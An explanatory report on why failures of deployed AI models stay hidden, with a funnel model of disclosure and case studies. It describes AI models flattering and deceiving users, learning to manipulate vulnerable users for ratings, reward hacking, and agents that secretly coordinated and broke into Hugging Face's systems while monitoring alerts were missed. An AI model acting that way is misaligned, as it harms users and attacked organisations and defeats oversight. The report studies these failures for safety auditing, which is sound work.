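# Unknown failures in deployed AI models: why public incidents show only some of them, and how audits can find the rest

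## What counts as a failure, and who is placed to see it

A language model is a computer program that has learned from a very large body of text to write replies to requests. Chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude run on language models. Companies test their models before release, but some faults come to light only when millions of people use a model for purposes nobody at the company tried, and some may never come to light. Whether a fault is found depends largely on whether anyone is in a position to notice it. If a chatbot insults a user, the user knows at once and can complain. But if it gives slightly worse advice to people who write imperfect English, each of them gets an answer that looks reasonable, without seeing the better answer someone else got to the same question.

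### Terms

In *The Mechanisms of AI Harm*, a study of more than 200 cases for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Hoffmann (2025) uses the term "AI failure" for any case in which a system makes an error, malfunctions, gets worse over time or produces biased output. This definition covers both the insult and the poor advice. A *failure mode* is a recurring way in which a model behaves badly. For example, a tendency to invent court rulings is a failure mode, and one invented ruling is a single occurrence of it.

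An *incident* is an event in which someone alleges that an AI system caused harm or nearly caused it. This is close to the wording of the AI Incident Database, a public archive that volunteers fill mostly with news articles. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body that keeps a second such collection, defines incidents more narrowly, as Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*. The OECD requires actual harm for an incident, and calls an event or circumstance that could plausibly lead to one a *hazard*. A near miss is therefore an incident in the AI Incident Database but a hazard under the OECD's definition. The OECD's *Name it to tame it* lists the relevant harms, which range from injury and disrupted infrastructure to breaches of human rights and damage to communities.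 Slightly worse advice from a model could cause some of these harms, but it doesn't count as an incident until someone identifies a particular event and connects it to the model.

*Prevalence* is the share of uses in which a given failure occurs, and *exposure* is the number of occasions on which it could have occurred. When exposure is low, prevalence can be low even if the model fails every time. For example, a chatbot can mishandle a conversation about suicide only if a user starts one, and OpenAI reported in October 2025 that about 0.15% of its weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning. A model that got every one of those conversations wrong would still fail fewer than two users in a thousand in a given week. Mengesha and colleagues used that figure and others to make a rough estimate for the United States. They estimated that people had about 4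 million such conversations with chatbots in 2024, and that the chatbot encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it in 2.4 million of them. For 2025, their estimates are 12 million and 4 million. The number of bad answers therefore grew by two thirds, while their share of these conversations fell from 60% to about 33%. Both shares are probably too high, since they rest on OpenAI's results for especially difficult conversations. The estimate also assumes that other companies' chatbots do about as well as OpenAI's.

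Three more terms concern the search for failures. An *evaluation* is a prepared test of a model's abilities or behaviour, usually run before release. The simplest kind is a fixed set of questions with a rule for scoring the answers. In *red teaming*, testers try to make a model misbehave. An *audit* is a systematic search for a model's problems, including ones nobody has named in advance. Including those problems matters because an evaluation can find only what its designer thought to ask about. Either the developer or outsiders can carry out an audit, but *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) uses the word only for work by third parties who assess a developer's systems and check its safety claims with "deep, secure access to non-public information".

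### Known, rare and unknown failures

Some failures are common and known to every developer, such as language models stating false things with confidence. A few hundred factual questions are enough to estimate how often a given model does this.

Other failures are known but rare, and ordinary tests are too small to find them reliably. If a failure occurs in one of every 100,000 conversations, a test of 1,000 prompts has about a 1% chance of showing even one case, while a service that handles ten million conversations a day will produce about a hundred cases daily. *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues, 2024), a study by OpenAI researchers, compared the answers that the company's models gave to users with male and female names, and found harmful gender stereotypes in fewer than 0.1% of the pairs overall. The rate varied considerably, and was above 2% when GPT-3.5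 Turbo, the oldest model in the study, was asked to write a story.

A failure is unknown when neither the developer nor the public has yet identified it, so the only examples anyone can give are former ones. Unknown failures are not necessarily rare. Hoffmann describes an algorithm that Arkansas used to set the hours of home care for people with disabilities. It mishandled conditions such as diabetes and cerebral palsy and got the calculation wrong for more than 19% of beneficiaries. People complained, but neither the state agency nor the vendor found the error until a lawsuit forced them to inspect the software.

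The line between known and unknown failures is also blurry. A developer may know about a failure mode in general but have no test for it in the next model. OpenAI was in this position when it released an excessively flattering version of GPT-4o in April 2025.

### From training to release

After withdrawing that version, OpenAI published an unusually detailed account of its process, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The post describes OpenAI's practice in the spring of 2025 and announces changes to it, but it is still a useful guide to where failures can be seen.

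OpenAI first takes a model that has already learned from text and trains it further on examples of good answers. It then applies reinforcement learning, in which a set of *reward signals* scores the model's answers on such things as correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. At this stage a developer can see how the model does on the qualities it chose to score, but not a fault that earns a good score. OpenAI notes that user feedback sometimes favours the more agreeable answer.

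OpenAI then runs prepared tests. Some measure mathematics, coding, conversation and personality. Others cover safety, and OpenAI does not release a model that fails them. At the time, most of the tests that could block a launch concerned direct harm by a malicious user. OpenAI also had tests for false statements and deception, but used them more to track progress than to block a launch. For its most capable models and for risky new products, the company adds red teaming by its own staff and by outsiders. Red teaming can reveal what a determined person can get out of a model, including risks nobody had listed, but it gives little idea of how often an ordinary user would run into them.

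Staff who know how the model should behave also talk to it, in what the company informally calls "vibe checks". This is the only stage before release at which a person may notice something odd that no test covers. However, the checks produce only impressions, which are hard to defend when the test results are good.

The company then runs an A/B test, a small trial in which a few users get the new model while the rest keep the old one, and compares ratings, preferences and patterns of use. The test will show if users dislike the new model on average. But a fault that users enjoy will look like an improvement, and one that affects only a small group will not be visible in the average unless someone breaks the figures down by group.

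Then the developer releases the model to everyone and monitors it. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report for the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, explains why earlier tests cannot replace this monitoring. Tests take place in controlled conditions, a model may answer the same request differently each time, and some models can recognise when they are being tested. Real use is also more varied than the tests. But participants in the center's workshops complained that it is often unclear what to monitor, and the most informative conversations may be private.

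### Who can see what

Even after a model is released, different people hold the evidence of its failures. Hoffmann distinguishes the developer, which builds a model, from the deployer, which puts it to use, and from the user. When an insurance company runs a customer-service chatbot on OpenAI's GPT-5, OpenAI is the developer, the insurer is the deployer and the insurer's customers are the users. Other people may be affected without using the system.

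| Party | What it can see | What it usually cannot see |
|---|---|---|
| A single user | Their own conversations: an insult, a refusal, a mistake in a subject they know | Answers to other people; mistakes in subjects they do not know |
| An affected third party, such as a job applicant or a benefit claimant | The consequence: a rejection, a cut, a false statement about them | The request and the answer; how others fared; often, whether a model played any part |
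| A journalist or researcher | Complaints, court files, public data; answers to as many test prompts as they can afford to send | Most real conversations, and so the prevalence of a failure in real use |
| The developer with its records | Conversations on its own service in very large numbers, user ratings, earlier versions of the model, its internal workings | What users did with the advice; much of the use that passes through deployers; anything nobody looks for |
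| An outside auditor | Whatever the developer opens to them, from bare prompts and answers to internal records | Whatever the developer withholds or the terms of the audit leave out |

The developer's row is the strongest for most purposes, but it has gaps. Rao and colleagues write, citing earlier work, that developers, hosts and providers each hold only part of the information. They add that the law or a contract with a business customer may prevent them from pooling it.

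Organizations that hold the records may also fail to examine them. Hoffmann describes software that the testing company ETS used to catch people who sent a stand-in to take the English test for a British visa. Over three years, it marked 97% of the recordings as suspicious. Two staff members reviewed each marked test, and they declared more than half of them invalid. The British government then cancelled visas and began deportations. An honest candidate knew that the accusation was false but could not know that the software had marked nearly every other candidate's recording too. ETS had the 97% figure but evidently drew no conclusion from it.

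Outsiders can sometimes find a failure by comparing many people's results. The news organisation ProPublica analysed the scores of more than 18,000 people whom American courts had assessed with COMPAS, a program that predicts whether a defendant will offend again. It found that COMPAS wrongly labelled Black defendants as high-risk almost twice as often as white defendants. No defendant could have learned that from their own score. Programs like this produce one score or verdict per person, which makes their results fairly simple to compare, while conversations with chatbots are harder to compare.

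### Failures visible only in comparison

ChatGPT can store a user's first name. To test whether the name changes its answers, Eloundou and colleagues took the first message of real chats, generated answers to it under different names, and had another language model judge the differences. A single pair of answers can't establish bias, because the model's answers vary by chance. Mary may be advised to become a nurse and John a doctor, and on the next attempt the advice may be reversed. So the researchers counted how often the answers fit a stereotype and how often they reversed it, and took the difference. Some patterns, such as simpler language for one group, appeared only across several thousand chats. The researchers write that such name bias could reinforce stereotypes "in aggregate even if they are undetected by any single user".

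The results were mostly reassuring, with no significant difference between groups in the accuracy or clarity of the answers. But a name reveals little about a person, and the method misses whatever a model picks up from the way people write. Nobody outside OpenAI can repeat the study on the same chats.

In *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk*, Kearney, Binns and Gal (2025) tested whether the way people write changes the factual answers they get from a model. They used 8,011 recorded conversations from 1,396 people whose sex, ethnicity and age were on file. They placed each conversation before the same factual questions, such as whether a given symptom calls for a doctor, and compared the answers each group received from two freely available models, Llama 3 and Qwen3. In some fields, the answers for Black and white users, or for women and men, differed significantly on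 more than half of the questions. For the medical and legal fields, however, the researchers had picked the questions on which each model was least certain, so the proportion is only weak evidence of how often answers change on easy questions.

*AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* summarises a study in which Omar and colleagues gave nine models 1,000 emergency cases, each in 32 versions that differed only in the patient's social description. All nine models recommended advanced scans significantly more often for patients described as having high incomes. A real patient's case has only one version, so it can't reveal this difference by itself.

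The people a model serves less well may also be badly placed to notice, since someone who asks a question because they do not know the answer has little chance of recognising a bad one. In *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024) put short user biographies before multiple-choice questions. Claude 3 Opus, now an old model, declined to answer almost 11% of the time when the biography described a foreigner with little education and weak English, against 3.6% with no biography. Few people introduce themselves to a chatbot this way, as the researchers acknowledge.

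Large comparisons alone do not settle the matter. In *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026) ran 14.8 million prompts through three models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.2, and signalled the user's race by first name, dialect, earlier conversation or plain statement. The kind of signal affected the answers more than the race did. The shifts in the answers correlated at 0.98 between Black and white users when the kind of signal was the same, but at only 0.66 between different kinds of signal for the same race. With names or earlier conversations, the average gap between the races was close to zero. This fits poorly with the findings of Kearney and colleagues, who also used earlier conversations, but tested other models and counted differences question by question. In GPT-5.2's legal advice, some signals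 indicated better treatment of Black users and others indicated worse.

In *Dialect vs Demographics*, Haq and Saldías (2026) found a similar reversal in two smaller models. The models refused more often when a user said he was Black. They almost never refused requests in African American dialect, but their answers to those requests were less carefully filtered. Two friends who asked a chatbot the same question and got different advice could not tell whether the cause was a name, a turn of phrase or chance.

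## Why some failures become public and others do not

Suppose the chatbot really did give one friend worse advice because of the way she writes. The public would learn of it only if someone noticed the difference, suspected the chatbot, kept both answers and passed them to a person willing to publish them. Mengesha and colleagues describe this path as a funnel with six steps: detection, attribution, recording, disclosure, capture by a database, and fit with the database's scope. A failure that drops out at any step never reaches the record.

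### The six steps

*Detection* means that somebody notices the harm. Many failures go unnoticed because they are subtle, slow or spread thinly over many people. Jiao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice*, collected 1,331 publicly reported AI incidents involving children, including two that differ sharply in how easy the harm was to notice. In one, a weapons detector at a school near Baltimore mistook a student's bag of chips for a gun, and armed police handcuffed the student. Everyone present could see the mistake. In the other, a fourteen-year-old boy talked for months with a character on Character.AI, a service whose chatbots play invented personalities, and then died by suicide. Jiao and colleagues point out that no single message in such a relationship needs to look unsafe. A parent who read one page of the conversation might have found nothing to worry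 about. The death drew attention to the case, but a similar attachment that only made a child lose sleep or friends would probably have gone unnoticed.

*Attribution* means that someone recognises the harm as an AI failure. People tend to miss the failure at this stage when the harm has another plausible cause. A job applicant wrongly rejected by a screening program will usually blame the employer or their own CV. Even people who notice odd behaviour in a chatbot may not regard it as a fault. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) covers online discussions of sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter people or agree with them when they are wrong. Many users believed that OpenAI had made ChatGPT sycophantic on purpose, to keep people engaged, and some blamed the users. Only about 0.05% of the discussion named training on human approval as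 the main cause. People who think flattery is intended have little reason to report it as a malfunction.

*Recording* means that someone documents the harm and the record survives. If a voice assistant reads out the wrong dose of a medicine, no record remains unless the service keeps a transcript, and asking again may not produce the same answer. Records of a pattern can also disappear along with the system that produced it. Mengesha and colleagues imagine a credit-scoring model, in a country where people don't speak English, that penalises residents of certain postcodes. No single resident can afford to pursue a complaint, no journalist writes about it, and the lender eventually replaces the model before anyone has identified the problem.

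*Disclosure* means that a record of the failure reaches someone who reports it. Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2025) studied 499 public incidents in *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* and identified two groups with reason to keep quiet. Companies have little incentive, and often no duty, to publish problems they find while designing and testing a product. People who use AI at work or university without permission also tend to hide it. For example, an accountant whose chatbot miscalculated a client's tax may correct the figure and tell no one. In other cases, the injured person is unable to complain. Jiao and colleagues note that a harmed child is often not the person who accepted the terms of service or who can seek redress.

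*Capture* means that a database includes the report. Most volunteers who contribute to the AI Incident Database submit articles they happen to read, so it can easily miss a small Portuguese newspaper's story about a faulty benefits chatbot.

The last condition is *scope*, meaning that the report has to fit the database's definition of an incident. Li and colleagues also drew on AIAAIC, another public archive of AI incidents and controversies, which defines an incident as a "sudden" event. Harms that build up over months or years, such as a loss of critical thinking among people who rely on chatbots, involve no such event. Similarly, OpenAI published a finding that its models' answers sometimes contained gender stereotypes, but the finding is a rate measured across many chats, not an event with a date.

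Capture and scope matter only to someone who relies on a database. A failure can fill the newspapers without passing either of them.

### Multiplying the steps

Each step has a probability, taken among the cases that passed the steps before it. The chance that a case ends up in a public database is the product of the six:

P(public) = P(detected) × P(attributed) × P(recorded) × P(disclosed) × P(captured) × P(in scope)

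The probabilities of passing each step multiply, so moderate obstacles at several steps can keep nearly all failures from becoming public. If half of the failures that reached each step passed it, fewer than 2 in 100 would pass all six. Mengesha and colleagues write that biases in visibility, language, media interest and victims' ability to speak up "compound multiplicatively".

They give no numbers for the steps, so this example is invented. It compares a chatbot that insults a user with one that gives subtly bad advice. For simplicity, it assumes that the database picks up every published report and that all of them fit its scope.

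| Step | Insult | Subtly bad advice |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | 0.9 | 0.05 |
| Attribution | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Recording | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Disclosure | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Capture | 1 | 1 |
| Scope | 1 | 1 |
| Public cases per 1,000 | 81 | 0.5 |

If the two failures happened equally often, the public would hear of 162 insults for every piece of bad advice. If bad advice were ten times as common, the public would still hear of 16 insults for every piece of bad advice. Anyone who used the public cases to decide which failure to work on first would wrongly choose insults.

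The product also shows which improvements would help. If everyone who had a record of a failure reported it, disclosure would rise from 0.2 to 1, and 405 of every 1,000 insults and 2.5 of every 1,000 cases of bad advice would become public. Both numbers are five times larger than before, but the ratio between them is still 162 to 1. A better database would not change the ratio either, because the whole difference arises at detection and attribution. If disclosure stayed at 0.2 but someone systematically checked the chatbot's advice, raising detection to 0.5 and attribution to 0.9, 45 of every 1,000 cases of bad advice would become public, 90 times as many as without the checks.

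Nobody has measured these probabilities for real failures. The closest evidence comes from Mengesha and colleagues, who estimated that there were roughly 2.4 million bad answers about self-harm in 2024 and found two matching cases for that year in the AI Incident Database. Even if their estimate were a hundred times too high, the database would hold fewer than one in 10,000 of those answers.

### Cases and kinds

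One well-documented case can be enough to reveal a failure mode to a developer, which can then search its own records for others. The public record could therefore omit nearly all cases and still include most kinds of failure.

To see when this happens, let *q* be the chance that a single case becomes public, and let *n* be the number of cases. If the cases are independent, the chance that all of them stay hidden is (1 − q)^n. The chance that at least one becomes public is therefore

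1 − (1 − q)^n

For the insult in the invented example, *q* is 0.081, so 36 cases give a 95% chance that at least one becomes public. For the bad advice, *q* is 0.0005, and reaching the same chance takes about 6,000 cases. A service with ten million conversations a day would produce that many in two months, even if the failure occurs in only one of every 100,000 conversations. An insurance company's internal assistant that handles 10,000 conversations a day and fails at the same rate would need more than 160 years. Wide use is therefore fairly good at exposing failures that each user has a small chance of noticing, and people are partly right to say that the public would surely have heard of a serious fault in a popular chatbot.

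Wide use does not expose failures that no user can notice. If the chance of noticing each case is zero, it stays zero for any number of cases. For example, if a chatbot gives worse advice to people with a certain name or dialect, a hundred million of them are no more likely to notice than one, because each sees only their own advice.

Using an average value of *q* can also overstate how many failure modes become public. Suppose the average *q* across many failure modes is 0.0005. If every one of them had that value, 10,000 cases of each would expose more than 99% of them. If half had a *q* of 0.001 and the other half had a *q* of zero, the average would be the same, but only half would ever become public. The second situation is probably closer to the truth, because the reasons one user doesn't notice a failure often apply to all other users.

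One public case may not be enough to reveal a failure mode, because a single piece of bad advice looks like an accident and often is one. If people needed three reports before they suspected a pattern, 6,000 cases of bad advice would have about a 58% chance of revealing the failure mode, compared with 95% if one report were enough. A single insult, however, is embarrassing enough for the company to investigate.

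### What repairs leave behind

When a failure becomes public, the developer usually tries to remove it, as OpenAI did after complaints about its flattering version of GPT-4o. These repairs leave hidden failures as a larger share of those that remain. Suppose a model has 100 visible failure modes and 100 hidden ones. Each release removes any given visible failure with probability 0.5, because people complain about it, and any given hidden one with probability 0.02, by luck. After five releases, about 3 visible failures (100 × 0.5^5) and 90 hidden ones (100 × 0.98^5) would remain on average.

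The model in this invented example has improved, going from 200 failure modes to about 93. But visible failures have fallen by 97%, while the total has fallen by only a little more than half. A user who remembers the first release, or an outsider who counts complaints, will therefore think the model has become far more reliable than it has.

In *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* (2022), John Wentworth argues that some repairs increase the number of hidden failures, an effect this calculation leaves out. He imagines a software executive who worries about errors and pays programmers to reduce the number of error messages on his dashboard. The programmers soon find that the easiest way to earn the money is to stop the software from reporting errors. The dashboard improves, but customers have as much trouble as before, and later more, because nobody finds out about new problems.

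Wentworth thinks that training a model on human approval works in the same way. It fixes some of the problems that people can see, but it also favours answers whose faults people overlook, so the remaining problems become harder to find. This happens as long as people systematically overlook certain mistakes, even if the model is not clever and does not intend anything.

Suppose that half of the repairs to visible failures in the invented example only hide the failures. After five releases there are still three visible failures, but about 136 hidden ones instead of 90. Complaints are the same in both versions of the example, so nobody could tell from them which kind of repair the developer had been making.

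Wentworth also describes problems that testing misses because nobody thought to look for them. Leaded petrol made engines run more smoothly, but a laboratory test of an engine could not have revealed what decades of lead in the air would do to people. He responds to the objection that organisations have always hidden problems from themselves and humanity has survived. He argues that these problems often come out through a disaster, and that until recently no such disaster could have killed everyone. He is mainly worried about AI systems much more powerful than present ones, though he says that the argument about overlooked mistakes holds for weak systems too.

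Fixing a reported failure can also fix failures that nobody has reported. Developers usually retrain the model rather than correct a single answer, and retraining can change a general tendency that causes many different failures. Suppose a model flatters poets and also wrongly tells patients that their symptoms are harmless, but only the flattery is noticed. If both failures come from a tendency to please, training that removes the tendency will also fix the patients' problem, even though nobody complained about it. Finding a visible failure may also teach the developer how to search for others like it.

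How much this helps depends on how often a repair also fixes failures that nobody saw. If each release had a 30% chance of removing any given hidden failure, instead of 2%, about 17% of the hidden failures would survive five releases, rather than 90%. Wentworth's argument is strong if repairs fix few hidden failures and often turn visible ones into hidden ones, and weak if repairs usually remove a cause that visible and hidden failures share. Only experiments can settle which is more common.

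### Experiments on training for approval

Most of the relevant experiments concern *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, or RLHF. In RLHF, the scores come from a *reward model*, which is trained on people's choices between pairs of answers to predict which answer they would prefer. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) describes the method formally and defines sycophancy as a tendency to endorse a false belief that the user has revealed in the prompt, a narrower meaning than ChatGPT's users give the word.

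The usual version of the method also keeps the model from drifting too far from its original behaviour. In its ideal form, training multiplies the original probability of each answer by e^(r/β), where *r* is the answer's score, then rescales the results to add up to one. A larger *β* keeps the model closer to its original behaviour. Suppose a model has three faults, each appearing in 10% of its answers, and we consider each fault separately. People dislike the first, like the second and cannot see the third. If the first fault lowers an answer's score by 2β and the second raises it by 2β, training reduces the first to about 1.5% of answers and increases the second to about 45%. The third does not affect the score, so it stays at 10%. In theory, then, training on approval does not change how often an invisible fault appears, and it makes a fault that people like much more common.

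Training can also make faults harder to see. In experiments reported in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), people judged a model's answers before and after RLHF. Approval rose, but the answers did not necessarily become more correct. The evaluators made more mistakes after the training. In particular, they accepted wrong answers substantially more often and with more confidence. In terms of the six steps, training had lowered the chance of detection, as Wentworth had predicted two years earlier.

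But when the same researchers trained models with a more accurate reward, the answers became more correct and the wrong ones misled people far less often. This suggests that flaws in the original reward caused the problem, rather than reinforcement learning itself. Developers can take only limited comfort from this result, because a reward can be accurate only about things that somebody knows how to check.

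*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams and Carroll, 2024) trained models on feedback from simulated users. The models reliably learned to manipulate or deceive users to get good ratings. When only 2% of the users were vulnerable to such tactics, the models learned to recognise those users and behaved properly with everyone else. Wide use may not expose this kind of failure, because most users have nothing to report and the vulnerable ones are pleased with the responses they got. A tester who posed as an ordinary user would probably find nothing either. However, the users were simulated, and the researchers rewarded the models directly for user feedback. The effect may be weaker if a company combines user ratings with other rewards.

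*Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation* (2026) summarises a 2025 experiment in which Han and colleagues trained a reward model on production traffic, meaning real users' conversations with a released model. The reward model predicted whether a user would react positively, and training a language model on these predictions improved it in live use. The training also pushed the language model towards *reward hacking*, which means earning a high score without doing what the developer wanted, and the researchers had to balance the new reward against helpfulness and safety. The 2026 paper tries to make such hacks easier to diagnose by predicting several distinct user behaviours over different periods instead of one reaction.

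Developers who train models on user feedback also risk training them on feedback from malicious users. *LLM Hypnosis* (2025) found that a small amount of malicious feedback can plant false information in a model, which then repeats it to other users. The attackers needed no special access and only rated answers the model had already given. People who later receive the false information cannot tell where it came from and may have no reason to doubt it.

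The most direct evidence about real conversations comes from *Who's in Charge?* (2026), which examined user feedback on Anthropic's Claude. The researchers looked for conversations with "disempowerment potential", in which relying on the model could weaken people's control over their own beliefs or decisions in a way they would later regret. These made up a small share of the total, but the ones flagged as moderate or severe received a thumbs-up more often than the average conversation. A company that relied on complaints would therefore not hear about potentially harmful answers that users liked, and one that trained on ratings alone could make such answers more common.

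The researchers then tested a preference model, a kind of reward model, that its developers had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. On artificial prompts, it sometimes scored the more disempowering answer higher. This is evidence that training for more than user satisfaction does not remove the weakness. But it is hard to say how much of this counts as a failure. As the researchers acknowledge, people may simply want to defer to an assistant, and a thumbs-up given at the time does not show whether the user regretted the conversation a year later.

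Developers can cause a less visible failure when they improve something users notice. According to the title of a 2026 *Nature* paper cited in *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026), training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy. Users can tell at once that a chatbot is cold, but they cannot easily tell when a friendlier one has become less accurate.

None of this work tests whether repairing a known fault also fixes related faults that nobody has seen. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) comes closer, although it does not concern training for approval. It studies *emergent misalignment*, in which a model trained on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure code, begins to behave badly on unrelated subjects. It examines three common ways of preventing or repairing this: mixing harmless examples into the bad ones, training the model afterwards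 on helpful and honest answers, and *inoculation prompting*, which adds to the training examples an instruction to produce the bad behaviour, so that the model is less likely to learn to do it unasked.

All three repairs lowered the overall rate of bad behaviour, including on subjects that had little to do with the bad training examples. This supports the reply to Wentworth, because the repairs evidently reached a general tendency. But some of the bad behaviour survived and appeared only when a prompt resembled those examples. Given such a prompt, the repaired models behaved as badly, and on as wide a range of subjects, as unrepaired models. A standard test with ordinary prompts did not reveal this, so the repairs looked more successful than they were.

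Repairs can remove faults that nobody listed, so a chance of 0.02 per release may be too pessimistic for failures with a common cause. But the same repair can turn a widespread fault into one that appears only in certain conversations, and a developer that tests with ordinary prompts will count either outcome as a cure. The researchers found the remaining fault because they had chosen the bad examples themselves and knew what kind of prompt might trigger it. A developer that doesn't know where a fault came from may not know which prompts to try.

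## How recent failures came to light

Companies seldom publish when they found a fault in one of their models. Since 2025, however, OpenAI and Anthropic have described several failures in enough detail to show who knew about them and when, and journalists and Australian officials have supplied dates for others. Six cases have enough dates to compare. Two affected chatbots in public use. In the other four, developers were training or testing AI systems when the systems entered other organisations' computers without permission.

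In each case, the *discovery delay* is the time from the start of a failure until someone who can stop it recognises it. The *disclosure delay* is the time from then until the public hears of it. The end of the discovery delay is a little arbitrary, because staff may see a sign of trouble weeks before anyone understands it.

### A flattering update to ChatGPT

The GPT-4o update of April 2025 combined changes involving user feedback, newer data, and memory (the feature that lets ChatGPT use stored information about a person). Each change had looked like an improvement on its own. One added a reward signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

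The checks before release gave little warning. Results on the prepared tests were generally good, including on tests of behaviour, but none of the tests used to approve a release measured sycophancy. Staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, and OpenAI had researchers working on related problems such as emotional reliance. Some employees who tried the model by hand said it "felt" slightly off, but they did not identify sycophancy as the problem, and some were more concerned about a change in tone and style.

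The new model had good test results, and the small number of users who received it in the A/B test seemed to like it. OpenAI released the update despite the unease of a few employees, and later called the decision "the wrong call".

The trial on users counted the fault in the model's favour, since someone whose poor business plan has just received lavish praise may well press thumbs-up. The trial was also a weak check on the training, because one of the new reward signals came from the same buttons. A bad answer that users liked would count as a good one in both.

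A larger trial would only have made OpenAI more confident in the wrong decision. Suppose 55% of users preferred the flattering version. A majority would choose it in about 82% of trials with 100 users, and in practically all trials with 10,000.

OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, about three days after the release began, it could see from early use and feedback that the model was misbehaving. That night it changed the standing instructions the model receives before each conversation, and on Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI published a first statement that week and a full account on 2 May.

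OpenAI had not announced the update in advance because it expected the change to be subtle, but users noticed it. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* describes a user who pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations that celebrated hunger, which ChatGPT supplied. OpenAI does not explain why the public found in days what the trial had missed. One likely reason is that a few alarming screenshots can start a public complaint even if most users are content.

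The update also had effects that were harder to notice. It made the model more likely to confirm people's doubts, fuel their anger and encourage impulsive decisions. Someone who is told that their anger is justified has less reason to complain than someone who receives absurd praise. Without the flattery, the update might have stayed in use for much longer.

### Worse answers from Claude

In August 2025, users of Claude began to complain that its answers had got worse. They were right, but Anthropic took weeks to find out why. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) traces the decline to three faults in the computer systems that run Claude; the trained model had not changed.

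The first fault began on 5 August and sent about 0.8% of requests for the model Claude Sonnet 4 to servers configured for much longer inputs. Engineers introduced two more on 25 and 26 August. One occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers, and the other sometimes removed the most likely next word from consideration. On 29 August, a routine change to how Anthropic distributed traffic made the first fault much more common. In the worst hour, on 31 August, it affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests.

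The early complaints were hard to tell from the usual ones because the fault affected so few requests. If users normally complain about 2% of answers, and about 20% of those affected by the fault, the overall complaint rate rises from 2% to only about 2.1% when the fault affects 0.8% of requests, but to about 4.9% when it affects 16%. These complaint rates are invented, but the result fits what happened. Anthropic opened its investigation only in late August, after complaints had become more frequent and persistent.

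The complaints also seemed to contradict each other. Once a request had gone to the wrong server, later messages in the same conversation were likely to go there too, so one person could get a long run of bad answers while a colleague using the same model had no trouble. The three faults produced different symptoms at different rates, depending on which company's hardware was running the model, and to Anthropic it all looked like random variation.

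Anthropic's own tests did not show the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from a single mistake. The company's privacy rules limited engineers' access to conversations that users had not reported, which made the faults harder to reproduce. When complaints jumped on 29 August, nobody immediately connected them with the traffic change.

Engineers corrected or reversed the faulty changes between 2 and 12 September, but the first correction did not reach every platform until 18 September. The programmer Willison (2025) noted on 9 September that Anthropic's public status page listed a fault in Sonnet 4 lasting from 5 August to 4 September. According to that incident's log, Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025), the company had identified all the causes by 12 September. It published the detailed account on 17 September.

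The third fault shows how a repair can hide another problem. In December 2024, engineers noticed that the system occasionally dropped the most likely next word, and they added a workaround. They removed it in August 2025 because they believed they had corrected the underlying cause. They then discovered a deeper fault in another component, which the workaround had masked for about eight months without anyone at Anthropic knowing. Even then, the deeper fault came and went, and it could disappear when engineers switched on the tools they used to look for it.

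### Hugging Face and the missed warnings

The 2026 cases concern AI *agents*, which are language models connected to tools so that they can carry out long tasks, such as by running programs or searching the web. Before releasing a model, developers test whether agents can break into computers, to learn what the model could do for a criminal. These tests normally run in a sealed network with invented targets. In all four cases, agents reached real organisations during such a test or during other training and evaluation. Ordinary users could not have seen this, because the only evidence was in the records of the developers, their testing partners and the organisations that the agents entered.

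Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data, announced on 16 July 2026 that it had detected and stopped an AI agent inside its systems. Its investigators later recovered records of about 17,600 of the agent's actions, dated 9 to 13 July. OpenAI did not yet know that its own models were responsible. A security alert on 19 July led it to investigate. According to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), OpenAI found out when it asked Hugging Face to cancel certain access credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already done so. OpenAI (2026) made the connection public on 21 July.

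OpenAI discovered its part in the incident nine days after the main intrusion began on 11 July, but the behaviour that led to the incident had started earlier. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) dates the first sign to 12 May, when an agent in a training run used a shared software service to leave a request for other agents, although the agents were supposed to work separately. In late May, an internal team saw an agent exchanging messages in this way and also saw cases of forbidden internet access.

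According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), which cites OpenAI's technical report, a monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June. Responders traced the alert to the agents' message board, but the staff on duty decided the evaluation did not need to stop. On 4 July the agents' activity crashed the shared service. The security team opened an incident the next day and later rebuilt the service, and the cybersecurity evaluations resumed. The leaders responsible for that response did not realise that the agents had been communicating with each other, or why it mattered.

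People at OpenAI had therefore seen parts of the problem at least three times before the agents entered Hugging Face, but nobody had put the parts together. In a large company, one team can detect a failure while the people who could stop it remain unaware, so detection is not always the single event it appears to be in the six-step account. OpenAI concedes that, with hindsight, some of the early signals could have led to an earlier response. But it has not said how many similar alerts turned out to be harmless, and without that number nobody can tell how unreasonable the decision of 27 June was.

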